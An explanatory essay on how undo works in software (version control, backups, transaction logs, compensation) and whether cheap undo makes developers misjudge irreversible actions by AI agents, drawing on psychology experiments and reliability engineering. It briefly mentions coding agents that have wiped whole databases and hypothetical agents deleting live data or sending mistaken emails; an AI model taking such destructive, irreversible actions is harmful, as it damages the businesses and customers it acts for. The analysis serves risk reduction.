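# Cheap undo in software and the risk of agent actions that cannot be reversed

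## How undo works in software and where it stops

An AI agent is an AI system that can use tools to run commands, change files, call other companies' services and send messages, whereas a chatbot only writes replies. Many agents work alongside software developers, who have spent decades making their mistakes easy to undo. One worry is that this ease misleads the people who build and run agents, because some agent actions cannot be undone, such as sending an email, paying a stranger or deleting the servers a business runs on. Whether the worry is justified depends partly on how undo works and what it requires.

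Suppose a shop owner tells an agent to close an old discount scheme. The agent edits the file that sets prices on the website, deletes the database table that holds the discount codes, and emails a customer to say her code has expired. An hour later, the owner notices that the agent closed the wrong scheme.

Reversing the edit takes one command, provided someone saved the earlier version of the file. Restoring the table is harder because the shop needs a copy from before the deletion and someone with permission to restore it, and any codes issued after the copy was made will be missing. A copy doesn't help with the email, because the customer has already received it. The owner can write again to apologise but can't take back the first message.

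### Version control, backups and staging

Version control software records every saved state of a set of files so that a developer can go back to any of them. Git, the standard system, stores a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits, each covering the whole contents of a folder at one moment. MIT's course notes, *Version Control and Git*, explain that this is safe because nobody can alter a commit once it exists. To correct a mistake, a developer adds a new commit and moves a label, such as the one for the current version, to point at it, while the old commit stays in place.

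Even deletion often does little harm. When a developer deletes a branch (a named line of work), Git removes the name but keeps the commits, or saved snapshots, for a while. Git also logs which commit the developer had open at each point, so the usual way to recover the work is to find the lost commit in that log and give it a new name. In *Some things are never truly lost*, the developer Saidi (2026) describes accidentally deleting 46 commits, more than two weeks of work, and recovering them through Git.

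All of this depends on someone having committed the work. *Undoing Things*, a chapter of Git's handbook, says that committed work can almost always be recovered, but anything lost before a commit is "likely never to be seen again". An agent that overwrites a file containing a morning's uncommitted edits has therefore destroyed them, even though the folder is under version control. Recovery also has a time limit, because Git's routine clean-up discards snapshots that no branch, tag or other name leads to once they are a few months old, according to Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*.

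A backup is a separate copy of data from which someone can rebuild the original after a loss. It works only if whatever destroys the original leaves the copy intact. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, warns against treating replication as a backup. Replicas are live copies that a system automatically keeps identical. They protect against a fire in one data centre, but a mistaken deletion spreads to every copy, probably before anyone notices it. A page from communitiesuk, a UK government software site, also passes on reports of ransomware that encrypted an organisation's data together with the USB and network drives holding its backups, because those drives were connected at the time.

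One remedy is soft deletion, in which the system hides deleted data but keeps it for a set period. *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends this and adds that no customer account, not even an administrator's, should be able to delete the hidden data. The advice is aimed at intruders, but it applies equally to agents, since an agent working with an administrator's password can delete whatever the administrator can.

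Even a backup that survives restores data only approximately. In an example from Google, exporting a database takes 40 minutes, so a restore from the latest export may lose up to 40 minutes of work. Recovery is harder when the damage is discovered late. When Google studied 19 of its own data recoveries, the hardest involved slow corruption or deletion that was discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released. Recovery then requires merging an old copy with everything people have done since.

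Developers call the live system production, and a staging environment is a copy of it on which they try changes before those changes reach users. Staging limits the harm a failed trial can do, but it does not restore anything afterward. This protection requires the two systems to be actually separate. If they share a mail server, a test message can reach a real customer, and if they share a password, an agent working in staging can get into production. The copy also has to resemble production closely enough for a trial to be informative. No copy includes the customers, so a team can test sending an email in staging but cannot learn how a customer will react to it.

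### Transaction logs and the moment of commitment

Databases can also undo changes. A transaction is a group of changes that must take effect together or not at all, such as taking money out of one account and paying it into another. To guarantee this, the database keeps a transaction log, which Jim Gray described in *The Transaction Concept* (1981). The log records the old and new values for each change. If the program fails halfway or cancels the transaction, the database goes backwards through the log and restores the old values, which is known as rolling back. If a disk fails, the database starts from an older copy and goes forwards through the log to rebuild the current data.

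The log entry has to reach permanent storage before the changed data does. Otherwise a crash could leave a half-finished change on the disk with no record of what it had replaced. Jim Gray defined this rule at IBM, according to Bruce Lindsay's 2008 tribute, *Jim Gray at IBM*.

A database can roll back a transaction only until the transaction finishes, or commits. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) describes this limit in a published tool that agents use to write to SQLite, a small database system. The tool committed each update before it returned an answer, so when the experimenters issued the rollback command, there was no open transaction to roll back. They could recover the old values only because they had saved them separately. An agent that works through such a tool never has a chance to roll back, however good the database's log is.

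Gray explains that commitment is final because others may have acted on the result. Suppose a second transaction reads a value that the first has written, acts on it and commits. Undoing the first would then require undoing the second, which is already final. Databases therefore hide unfinished changes from everyone else until the commit. The customer who has read the shop's email is like that second transaction, and no database lock could have hidden the message from her once it arrived.

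### Gray's real actions

Gray sorted actions by what a system must do about them if a transaction fails. An *unprotected* action, such as writing to a temporary file, does not need to be undone. A *protected* action, such as changing a database record, can and must be undone. A *real* action cannot be undone, and his examples in 1981 were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings. In *A Conversation with Jim Gray*, a later interview in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, his examples were drilling a hole in a piece of metal, firing a missile and handing someone a dollar bill. Lindsay also counts messages that leave the database system as real actions, so the shop's email is a real action.

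Gray illustrated the difference with the Greek myth of the Labyrinth. Theseus unwound a ball of string on his way in and followed it back out. The string served as a log that let him undo his entry but not his killing of the Minotaur.

Gray's rule was that real actions wait until the transaction commits. When a program requests one, the system adds it to a list instead of carrying it out. If the transaction fails, the system discards the list and none of the actions happen. If the transaction commits, the system performs the listed actions. Each entry has a number so that, after a crash partway through the list, the system does not dispense the same cash twice. *Cordon* (2026), a design for agents, revives the idea by holding back an agent's outside effects until the whole task has passed a check.

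The rule keeps failed attempts from causing real actions, but it doesn't protect against an attempt that succeeds at the wrong thing. In the shop, every step ran without error, so the transaction would have committed and the email would have gone out on schedule unless somebody had used the wait to look at what the agent was about to do.

Some real actions also cannot wait. Gray gave the example of a human travel agent who negotiates with airlines, car rental firms and hotels in turn. Each booking is a finished transaction with another company, and the agent needs the answer to one before making the next. Gray conceded that the transaction concept as he had described it "crumbles under this example". Software agents do much of their work in the same way, using the response to one action to choose the next.

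### Compensation

When the traveller cancels, the travel agent cannot erase the bookings but can cancel each of them. Gray called such a cancellation a compensating transaction and noted that bookkeepers had worked this way long before computers. An accountant who finds an error leaves the faulty entry in the books and adds a second one to correct it. An employer who has underpaid someone makes another payment. Gray proposed that each completed step should record the action that would compensate for it, so that the system could run these actions if the customer changed her mind. If no such action existed, the system might send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

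Lindsay writes that real actions cannot be undone but can be compensated. His joking example is a fired missile, for which the compensation could be "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". This would correct the stock records, but whatever the missile hit would still be gone. A compensating action always repairs the records of whoever performs it, though it may not repair anything for the other party, who is better placed to judge whether it has.

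Database researchers later built the idea into a pattern called the saga, and recent systems such as SagaLLM and STRATUS adapt compensation and rollback to agents (*POLAR*, 2026).

### Reversible, compensable and irreversible actions

Gray and Lindsay apply the word "compensate" to any real action, even one that nothing could make up for. Writers on agents now usually treat such actions separately, which gives three classes. An action is *reversible* if someone with the means and authority can fully restore the earlier state. It is *compensable* if nobody can erase it but a second action can make up for it, as a refund does for a wrong charge. It is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately make up for the change.

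*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ is equivalent to id, the operation that changes nothing. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action, comp(*a*), leaves the world in an acceptable state. An action is irreversible if no compensation exists or compensation is prohibitively costly. *POLAR* notes that the older field of automated planning used a slightly broader definition of reversibility, which allowed a sequence of actions to serve as the inverse.

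The line around "reversible" is clear, but it can be absurdly strict. Waghmare and Sufi created a table with automatic numbering in SQLite, then dropped it, and found that an empty internal table remained. Hardly anyone would mind, but the database was not fully restored. The line between "compensable" and "irreversible" is much less clear, because "acceptable" and "prohibitive" are judgements, and the person who acted and the person affected may judge differently.

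Those judgements can differ widely for email. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate ordinary screens and buttons, classes a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. Waghmare and Sufi class the delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The two views are compatible if they are applied to different effects of the email. If the customer wrongly believes that her code has expired, a second message can correct her. If the email also contained another customer's address, the agent has disclosed that address to an outsider, and a correction cannot undo the disclosure. It is sensible to class an action by its worst effect, as Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scheme does with tools.

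### How the class changes with system, authority and time

The same command can fall into different classes on different systems. Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires that a full record of the earlier state exists, that the person or program acting already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help, and that no outside party has seen or acted on the change. Two systems that accept the same command can differ on any of these conditions.

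Snowflake, a service that hosts databases for companies, keeps a dropped table for a retention period of one day by default and up to 90 days on its more expensive plans, according to Snowflake's *Understanding & using Time Travel*. During that period, a user with ownership rights can restore the table with a single command, documented in Snowflake's *UNDROP TABLE*. For the next seven days, Snowflake may still be able to recover the data, but the customer cannot. Snowflake's *Understanding and viewing Fail-safe* calls this recovery best-effort and warns that it can take from several hours to several days. Customers can also set the retention period to zero. A dropped table then goes straight into the seven-day stage, unless it is a "transient" table, a cheaper kind for data needed only briefly, in which case it is permanently lost.

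| Circumstances of the same drop command | Who can restore the table | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Within the retention period | A user with ownership rights, in one command | Reversible |
| In the seven days after it | Only Snowflake, on a best-effort basis | Reversible if the recovery succeeds |
| After those seven days, with no other backup | Nobody | Irreversible, unless someone can rebuild the data |
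| Transient table, retention set to zero, no other backup | Nobody | Irreversible, unless someone can rebuild the data |

The command is worded the same way in all four rows. To know which row applies, an agent has to check the retention setting, the type of table and its own rights before it acts. Even in the top row, an agent without ownership rights depends on someone else.

Restoring a saved copy can also erase work that other people have done since it was saved, and no retention setting can prevent this. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a text file, added a later change to a different paragraph as a colleague might, and then undid the agent's edit by restoring the saved copy of the whole file. The restore erased the later change in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the two sets of changes and removed only the agent's kept the later change every time. Where both had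 changed the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was. Later work was also lost when an agent created a database table and a user then added a row to it. Dropping the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but deleted the user's row.

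## The case that cheap undo distorts how developers judge risk

A developer who has dropped dozens of tables and restored every one she needed has learned that she can recover dropped tables in her own database. That may not be true on the next system she uses, where someone may have set the retention period to zero. The worry is that easy undo will lead her to expect the same safety there without noticing the difference.

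When mistakes are easy to reverse, it is sensible to try something, look at the result and fix whatever went wrong. The argument is that developers who work this way every day come to do it without deciding to, and keep doing it even when an agent acts on things that nobody can restore. Careful developers could make this mistake too, because they would have learned the habit where it was good practice.

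### Who makes the argument

Tian Pan, who writes about building software, made a version of this argument in May 2026 in *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists*, an essay on tianpan.co. Pan calls letting an agent try things "a code habit, not a world habit". Most of the essay is about how agents plan, and whether agents learn to expect undo is a separate question from whether people do. But Pan also blames the people who set agents up for describing tools that send invoices, delete customers and transfer funds in the same list, format and neutral tone as a tool that looks up the weather. The list doesn't mark the first three as what Pan calls one-way doors, actions that nobody can take back. A developer who writes such a list has either overlooked the difference or assumed that it doesn't matter.

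In *When you can't press undo again*, Adam Kucharski recalls writing code as a doctoral student in Mathematica, a program for mathematical work that at the time could undo only the most recent edit. He noticed that he had begun to plan several steps ahead, as in chess. He also repeats a story from the journalist Michael Lewis about a programmer called Serge, who thought Russians were the best programmers on Wall Street because they had learned to program when computer time was scarce and had to think before they typed.

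These are anecdotes, and Serge's has another obvious explanation, that banks hired only the best of the Russians. Kucharski doesn't claim that easy undo makes developers misjudge agents. He is glad of GitHub, a service that stores projects and their histories, and he mentions only in passing that coding tools have wiped whole databases. His experience supports the idea that the consequences of a mistake change how people work. It also suggests that the habit can last, since he says he still values the foresight he learned when undo was rare.

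### When skipping a check is the right choice

Trial and error is reasonable when checking an action costs more than the average loss the check would prevent. If *p* is the chance of a mistake, *L* the loss it causes and *c* the cost of checking, the check is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. For example, if an agent makes a mistake in one action out of 100, and a person can catch it by spending $5 worth of time on a check, the check is worth making when the mistake would cause a loss of more than $500.

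Consider a $5 check on an action that has a 1% chance of being a mistake. If undoing the mistake costs $50, the expected loss from not checking is $0.50, so the check isn't worth paying for. If the mistake causes an irreversible loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $500, and the check is worth paying for even if it catches only half of the mistakes. A check that catches every mistake breaks even when a mistake costs $500.

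| | Mistake that someone can undo | Irreversible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Cost if it happens | $50 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss without a check | $0.50 | $500 |
| Cost of a check | $5 | $5 |
| Better choice | Skip the check | Check |

The agent is equally reliable in both columns, so a developer who asks only how often it goes wrong will treat the two cases alike. The figures also don't show that a business with $40,000 in the bank cannot treat one loss of $50,000 like a thousand losses of $50.

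Now suppose the two kinds of action arrive mixed together and the developer cannot tell them apart. If one action in 1,000 is irreversible, the average expected loss is about $1 per action, so checking every action for $5 each would cost more than it saved. Checking everything saves money only when more than about one action in 110 is irreversible. A developer who never checks can thus be doing the best she can on average while losing an expected $500 on each irreversible action. To do better, she has to know which actions are irreversible, and the uniform list of tools that Pan describes does not identify them.

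### Cheap mistakes and less planning

The best experimental support for the first step comes from psychologists who varied the effort needed to make a move in a puzzle. O'Hara and Payne reported three such experiments in *Planning and the user interface* (1999). They started from the idea that people balance thinking against acting, so they should plan more and act less when acting takes more effort.

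Their first experiment used the slide-jump puzzle, in which pieces move by sliding into a space or jumping over one another. The experimenters attached a penalty only to the undo command. Participants who faced this penalty planned more and solved the puzzle in fewer moves. Of the studies in the literature, this experiment comes closest to directly testing whether cheap undo discourages forethought, and it found that it does.

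The second experiment used the eight-puzzle, in which people slide eight numbered tiles into order around a square frame with one gap. After each move, the computer accepted no input for a while. Again people planned more and needed fewer moves. People undo a move in this puzzle by making another one, so the delay also made undoing slower. A third experiment found the same effect of delay in a task resembling office administration, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to puzzles.

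*Interfaces to Encourage Look-ahead* (Chambers, 2006), a doctoral thesis that Payne supervised, describes the slide-jump experiment as having a delay of about four seconds after every move. O'Hara and Payne's own summary describes a penalty on undo alone. If the delay followed every move, the experiment would be weaker evidence about undo in particular, because all actions were slowed.

Chambers also points out that fewer moves are only indirect evidence of planning, since people might look no further ahead but choose each move more carefully. One study in Chambers's review gathered more direct evidence by asking people to talk aloud while solving the eight-puzzle. Those using a version in which each move took more effort made more remarks about plans. The distinction matters little for the argument about developers, since either more planning or more care would reduce mistakes.

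A much older experiment at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, looked at attempts instead of single moves. In *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer* (Seven, Boehm and Watson, 1971), 20 people of varying experience worked on a planning problem with JOSS, an early interactive computer system. Eight could use the computer whenever they liked. The researchers locked the other twelve out for a fixed time after each set of results.

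In one experiment, people who had to wait five minutes between attempts at the computer did better work in less time, and used the computer less, than people with free access. An eight-minute wait was disruptive, especially for experienced users. Some participants also felt pressed to try something before they were ready. The experiment had only twelve people divided between the waiting times, and *Computer Systems Analysis Methodology* (Boehm, 1970) called it exploratory. The wait also delayed every new attempt, whether or not the last one had failed, so the experiment is more relevant to quick trials than to cheap undo.

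In the same study, participants also misremembered how they had solved the problem, and whether they accepted a system did not reliably indicate how well it worked. A survey of developers about how carefully they check their agents would have the same difficulty.

*The influence of Source and Cost of Information Access* (Gray and Fu, 2000) examines checking itself. (This is the psychologist Wayne Gray, not Jim Gray of the transaction log.) Students programmed a simulated video recorder to record television shows. For one group, grey boxes covered the details of each show, and a student had to move the mouse and click to see each detail. The students could do this as often as they wanted, but on successful attempts they looked only 1.31 times per show on average. They looked 149 times just before entering a setting and only 33 times just after entering one, when they could have confirmed it.

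These students relied on memory with more confidence than their results justified. They needed more attempts to program a show correctly twice in a row than students who had to memorise the details first. Gray and Fu suggest that people minimise the effort of the immediate step but may not minimise the effort of the whole task. A mistake meant only another attempt, so skipping some checks was reasonable, but the students seem to have skipped more than was good for them. If developers behave similarly, they may bring to agents a habit of skipping more checks than the arithmetic of the $5 check would justify.

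Results from other experiments are mixed. *Paying the price works* (Morgan and Patrick, 2013) found that people did better at a four-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it took more effort to look at the arrangement they were aiming for. But Chambers reviews several studies of a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, in which extra planning made little difference. One explanation is that people could see a good next move from the position of the discs and so correct a poor plan as they went. Chambers then required people to enter at least three moves of the eight-puzzle at a time. This did not reduce the total number of moves they needed, but a scoreboard that rewarded looking ahead worked better.

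Forethought therefore seems to matter most when people cannot easily correct their mistakes as they go. Developers who can easily undo their changes usually can correct mistakes this way, but not after an irreversible action.

### Whether the habit outlasts the conditions

So far this shows only that people adjust their behavior to how easily they can undo mistakes, which is sensible. Their judgment of risk is distorted only if they keep behaving as though undo were easy after it has stopped being easy.

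Gilmore, in *Interface Design*, describes an experiment that tested whether such behaviour persists. People solved a series of eight-puzzles on one of four versions of a program. The program responded after either half a second or two and a half seconds, and people moved the tiles by clicking either on the tiles themselves or on separate buttons beside the puzzle. Among those who clicked on the tiles, people averaged 93 moves per puzzle with the fast version and 35 with the slow one.

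Everyone then switched to the same program, with a delay of just under a second, and tried two new puzzles adapted from a British television game show. One resembled the eight-puzzle on a larger grid, and the other had tiles that slid along tracks with little room to pass. The differences between the groups persisted on both puzzles. On the puzzle with tracks, people who had practised on the slow versions used the fewest moves.

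This supports the idea that habits persist, because the habit survived a change of program and puzzle. But the new conditions were mild. People who had practised on the fast version faced an extra delay of less than half a second, and a wrong move still had almost no consequences. Someone who keeps an old way of working when each move takes half a second longer might well drop it at once on learning that the next mistake will cost $50,000, and Gilmore's experiment did not test that possibility.

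In an earlier experiment by O'Hara and Payne, which Chambers describes, people who had learned the eight-puzzle when moves took more effort still solved it efficiently when moves became easy. Kucharski's experience with Mathematica follows the same pattern. Both suggest that care learned when actions take effort can last, but the argument about developers depends on carelessness lasting after mistakes begin to have serious consequences.

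Interface effects also seem weaker in some other studies. Gilmore varied the interface style in a lesson about two-stroke engines and found no difference in what people learned. Chambers slowed the computer's responses in a puzzle about pouring water between jars. Performance improved, but less than with other changes, apparently because people adapted to the delay. If people can adapt to a delay within one experiment, developers might also adapt to irreversible actions, provided they recognise them.

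### What a clean record can hide

Easy undo may also affect what developers learn about risk. Because most mistakes do little damage, a developer can let an agent take hundreds of actions, see nothing terrible happen, and naturally conclude that the agent is safe.

Suppose that each action has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a disaster, independent of the others. A developer who watches 200 actions has about an 82% chance (0.999²⁰⁰) of seeing no disaster. She would have to watch nearly 700 before she was more likely than not to have seen one, and about 3,000 before the chance reached 95%.

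The record is also a poor guide to how large the risk is. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 per action, about 98% of people who watched 200 actions would have seen none. A clean record is therefore only slightly more likely with that agent than with one whose risk is 1 in 1,000. Yet that tenfold difference could determine whether a check is worthwhile. With $50,000 at stake, a $5 check guards against an expected loss of $50 if the risk is 1 in 1,000, but only $5 if it is 1 in 10,000.

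People could in principle allow for this by treating 200 uneventful actions as weak evidence. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how people actually choose when they learn about odds from experience. They asked 100 students at the Technion, an Israeli university, to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read a description of the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble. They could click as often as they liked before choosing for real money.

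In one choice that closely resembles the developer's, students could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, people who learned from experience chose as if rare events mattered less than their odds warranted, while those who read descriptions chose as if rare events mattered more.

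This was partly because students stopped looking early. They clicked a median of 15 times across both buttons, and on average across the problems, 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its odds implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 others. Much of the apparent misjudgement came from chance differences in what students saw. Those 12 students could defend their choice by pointing to the outcomes they had seen, as could a developer with a clean record.

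Recent outcomes also seemed to carry extra weight, so small samples were only part of the explanation. When Hertwig and colleagues split each student's clicks into an earlier and a later half, the earlier half predicted 59% of the final choices and the later half 75%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently. If recent outcomes do count for more, even a developer who once saw an agent destroy something may pay less attention to that risk after a few weeks without incident.

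Unlike the students in the button experiment, developers also read manuals, warnings and reports of other people's accidents. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* reports an experiment that gave people written odds and, later, feedback. They chose 25 times between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20. Before seeing any results, 51% chose the certain loss. From the sixth trial they saw what the result of each option would have been, and after that they took the gamble 65% of the time, an attitude Erev sums up as "it won't happen to me".

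The two options cost the same on average, so neither choice was a mistake. The experiment shows that experience can shift people towards risk even when they know the odds, but not that the shift leaves them worse off. Descriptions can also mislead people towards caution. In a classic study that Erev cites, only 20% of people preferred a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 to a certain loss of 5, although the average loss was the same. Someone who has only read about agent disasters may be too cautious for the same reason that a developer with a clean record is too relaxed.

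Erev proposes that people look for past occasions that resemble the present one and repeat whatever worked best then. Simple forgetting, with memory fading steadily, would not explain why people in later experiments were least likely to act on a rare outcome three trials after it happened and most likely 11 to 16 trials after it. If Erev's explanation applies to developers, an agent's request to delete a live table will remind them of all the earlier requests to delete test tables, which look almost the same and ended well. That would explain how the habit carries over from reversible actions to irreversible ones.

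It also suggests a partial defence, because developers can learn from each other's experience, though only if those who have seen a disaster tell the others. If ten developers have each watched 200 actions at the same 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance that none of them has seen a disaster is about 14%, compared with 82% for a single developer.

### Mistakes that end in a rescue

A developer may also draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, an event that only chance kept from ending in disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and a group of NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Both groups rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and gave a different rating only after a failure.

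Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses affect people's own decisions. In one experiment, everyone saw data about past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses, according to the online supplement. People with near-miss information chose the riskier option more often. They acted on a reduced sense of danger, though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely. A developer could likewise know an agent's error rate and still feel safe enough to skip the check.

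In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), both members of the public and experts in risk and natural disasters chose less insurance if they had been through a near miss, and some chose none, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. Those who had been through a near miss were also less willing to evacuate.

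A mistake that someone reverses is a near miss in this sense only if luck prevented the loss. When a developer restores a deleted table from a backup that her team has tested, a safeguard has worked as intended and she has good reason to feel reassured. It would be a near miss if the team's backup had failed and the table survived only because a colleague happened to have copied it the day before. In some real accidents, data has survived through a recovery route that nobody had planned. The table is restored in both cases, so people who look only at the result will learn the same thing from each.

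Near misses can also make people more careful, depending on how they see them. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more inclined to protect themselves. The pattern appeared in decisions about evacuating a home before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and among people with different levels of expertise.

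Dillon's *Close encounters* calls these "resilient" and "vulnerable" near misses, because the first kind makes a system look robust and the second makes it look fragile. An engineer could accurately report the same rescued table as "restored within the hour, no data lost" or as "restored from a copy that should not have existed", but Dillon's research suggests that readers of the second report would take more precautions.

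Researchers disagree about why near misses reassure people. Dillon thinks near misses change how people picture the consequences but not their estimate of the likelihood. Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, attributes the riskier choices to base-rate neglect, which means focusing on the details of a particular case and ignoring how often something happens in general. If Dillon is right, developers need to hear what one error by an agent could do, and telling them its error rate will help little. If Kirshner is right, they need to keep the general rate in mind when a particular case has turned out well.

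Evidence from outside the laboratory is less alarming. Dillon describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina left home before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the wasted evacuation only slightly affected their decisions. People facing a serious threat may be less influenced by a previous false alarm than experiments with imagined hurricanes suggest.

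### From these experiments to agents

The last step of the argument is untested. None of these studies measured how developers judge agents, and none had people who were used to cheap undo oversee a machine whose mistakes were permanent.

These studies differ from supervising an agent in more than subject matter. In the puzzles and gambles, people chose their own actions and saw the results at once. A developer who supervises an agent often decides whether to allow an action the agent has proposed, and may never learn how the customer reacted to the email. The study in which NASA staff rated a project manager comes closest, because they were judging someone else's decisions. But they already knew the outcome, whereas a developer has to decide before there is one.

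It would not be hard to test directly whether having a quick way to undo mistakes makes developers less careful with irreversible actions. Two groups could supervise the same agent for several weeks, with the same rate of mistakes, but only one group could undo them quickly. The experimenters could then ask both groups to approve the same action, tell them that nobody could reverse it, and count how many people checked it first. If quick undo distorts judgement, the group that had relied on it should check less often. Equal rates of checking would suggest that the habit of relying on undo does not carry over to irreversible actions.

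Developers' behavior in ordinary work does not settle whether easy undo distorts their judgment of risk. Experienced users of coding agents approve more actions automatically than beginners do, but this could be because of such a distortion or because experience has taught them which actions are safe.

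## The case that developers' habits are sound and the faults lie elsewhere

Experienced users may let an agent do more because they have learned which of its actions are safe. A defender of developers would go further and argue that the profession already knows how to deal with permanent mistakes. If an agent deletes a live database, the defender would blame a password the agent should not have had, or an untested backup, and would fix the fault with practices that predate agents.

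This defence draws on the work of engineers who run live systems, a business argument against too much caution, and data about what agents do. Few of the people cited here were replying to Pan, but their work bears directly on Pan's claim.

### How engineers protect live systems

Many software companies treat keeping a live service running as a separate job, which Google calls site reliability engineering. The *Introduction* to Google's book on the subject, written by the founder of its team, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Hilton (2017), an engineer at Google, wrote that the company assumes every new release may contain a bug. People who start from these assumptions do not treat a live system as a place to experiment.

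One protection is to limit what anyone can do. Google's engineers once needed full control of many machines to run most commands. Google, worried about intruders, then cut each engineer's rights to the minimum the job required. Engineers had to send requests to a program that made only the changes they were allowed to make and logged each request, who made it, and the result. An engineer allowed to install software on a machine could not use that permission to read other programs' logs there. A company could restrict an agent in the same way, letting it look up orders but not delete them.

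A staged release limits how many people a bad change can reach. Engineers give the new version to a small share of users, known as the canary, and withdraw it if the canary does worse than the rest. In an example from Google's *Canarying Releases*, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it receives 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail (0.05 × 0.20). Dauginis and Chen, in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, report that their company, CloudKitchens, makes over 80% of its service releases through canaries. They recommend the practice partly because AI is writing more of the code.

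A change freeze is a ban on releases for a set time. Google ties its freezes to an "error budget". If a service should be available 99.99% of the time, its budget is the remaining 0.01%, or about 13 minutes of downtime in a 90-day quarter. Developers can use those minutes for risky launches, but once they run out, Google may stop releases for the rest of the quarter.

After a significant incident, Google's engineers write a review that describes what happened, identifies the causes and assigns repairs, without blaming anyone. They value these reviews even more when the incident set off no alarm, because the review then exposes a gap in monitoring. In *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering*, Walcer, Guliani and colleagues describe an engineer who averted a major outage by unplugging a desktop computer before a bad change could spread from it. They concluded that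 every risky change needs a "big red button", a simple way to stop or revert it. In Dillon's terms, they saw the averted outage as a vulnerable near miss, the kind that makes people more careful.

Another incident at Google is closer to an agent accident. Engineers had set up a very large storage cluster to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, an automated program wiped the whole cluster because it was programmed to assume that a machine with an unused first disk held no data. Other live copies of the data survived. Google concluded that it should be careful about letting automation rely on indirect signs that an action is safe.

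### Whether that caution reaches agents

These practices show that parts of the industry take permanent damage seriously. They are weaker evidence that developers do, because companies have often made other people responsible for preventing it. According to Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale*, good software engineers may be unfamiliar with the pitfalls of launching a product to millions of people, so the company created a dedicated team to advise them.

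Where companies separate developers from operations staff, the two groups make different assumptions about risk. According to Google, when operations staff insist on a review before each launch, developers tend to have fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" and "incremental updates", which don't need a review. Such developers know the rules for a dangerous live system and look for ways around them. A developer who sets up an agent on her own may have no operations team to stop her.

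Much of this practice also relies on undo. A canary reduces the number of people who receive a faulty release, and engineers then roll the release back. If an agent is about to send a mistaken email to 10,000 customers, its owner can have it write to 5% of them first. She may then discover the mistake after 500 emails, which is far better than 10,000, but those 500 customers have already received it. A single bank transfer cannot be staged this way. The error budget likewise depends on users tolerating a few bad minutes. Google makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where a failure may do permanent harm to the person who depends on them.

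Limited permissions don't have this weakness. They prevent the action, so they work equally well whether or not anyone could have undone it.

Developers seem to carry some caution over to agents. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that experienced developers plan and supervise an agent's work, partly because they build production software with real stakeholders. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) and found similar care. The developers set limits before giving an agent any instructions, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the results.

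The developers interviewed aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Agent-written code was hard to review, so they treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. That shortcut is reasonable for code but would work poorly for refunds, because a test can show that the refund tool works without showing that a particular customer is owed the money. The interviews also covered a favourable group. All 17 developers used agents professionally and were chosen for their experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the interviewers.

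The rule that Pan thinks developers overlook has at least been published. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) tells engineers to limit an agent's freedom according to the task's risk and how cleanly someone could undo it. Osmani also warns that people who tire of approving requests give agents far broader access than the work needs.

### The cost of treating every decision as final

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote about one-way doors a decade before Pan applied the phrase to agents. In Amazon's 2015 letter to shareholders, he used it for decisions that are consequential and irreversible, or nearly so, and said people should make them slowly, after consulting others. He called most decisions two-way doors because people who dislike the result can go back through. He said individuals or small groups with good judgement should make these decisions quickly.

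Bezos worried that as companies grow, they use the slow process for reversible decisions too. He thought this led to "slowness, unthoughtful risk aversion" and too few experiments. In his next letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he asked of reversible decisions, "so what if you're wrong?" His successor, Andy Jassy, repeated the distinction in Amazon's letter for 2024.

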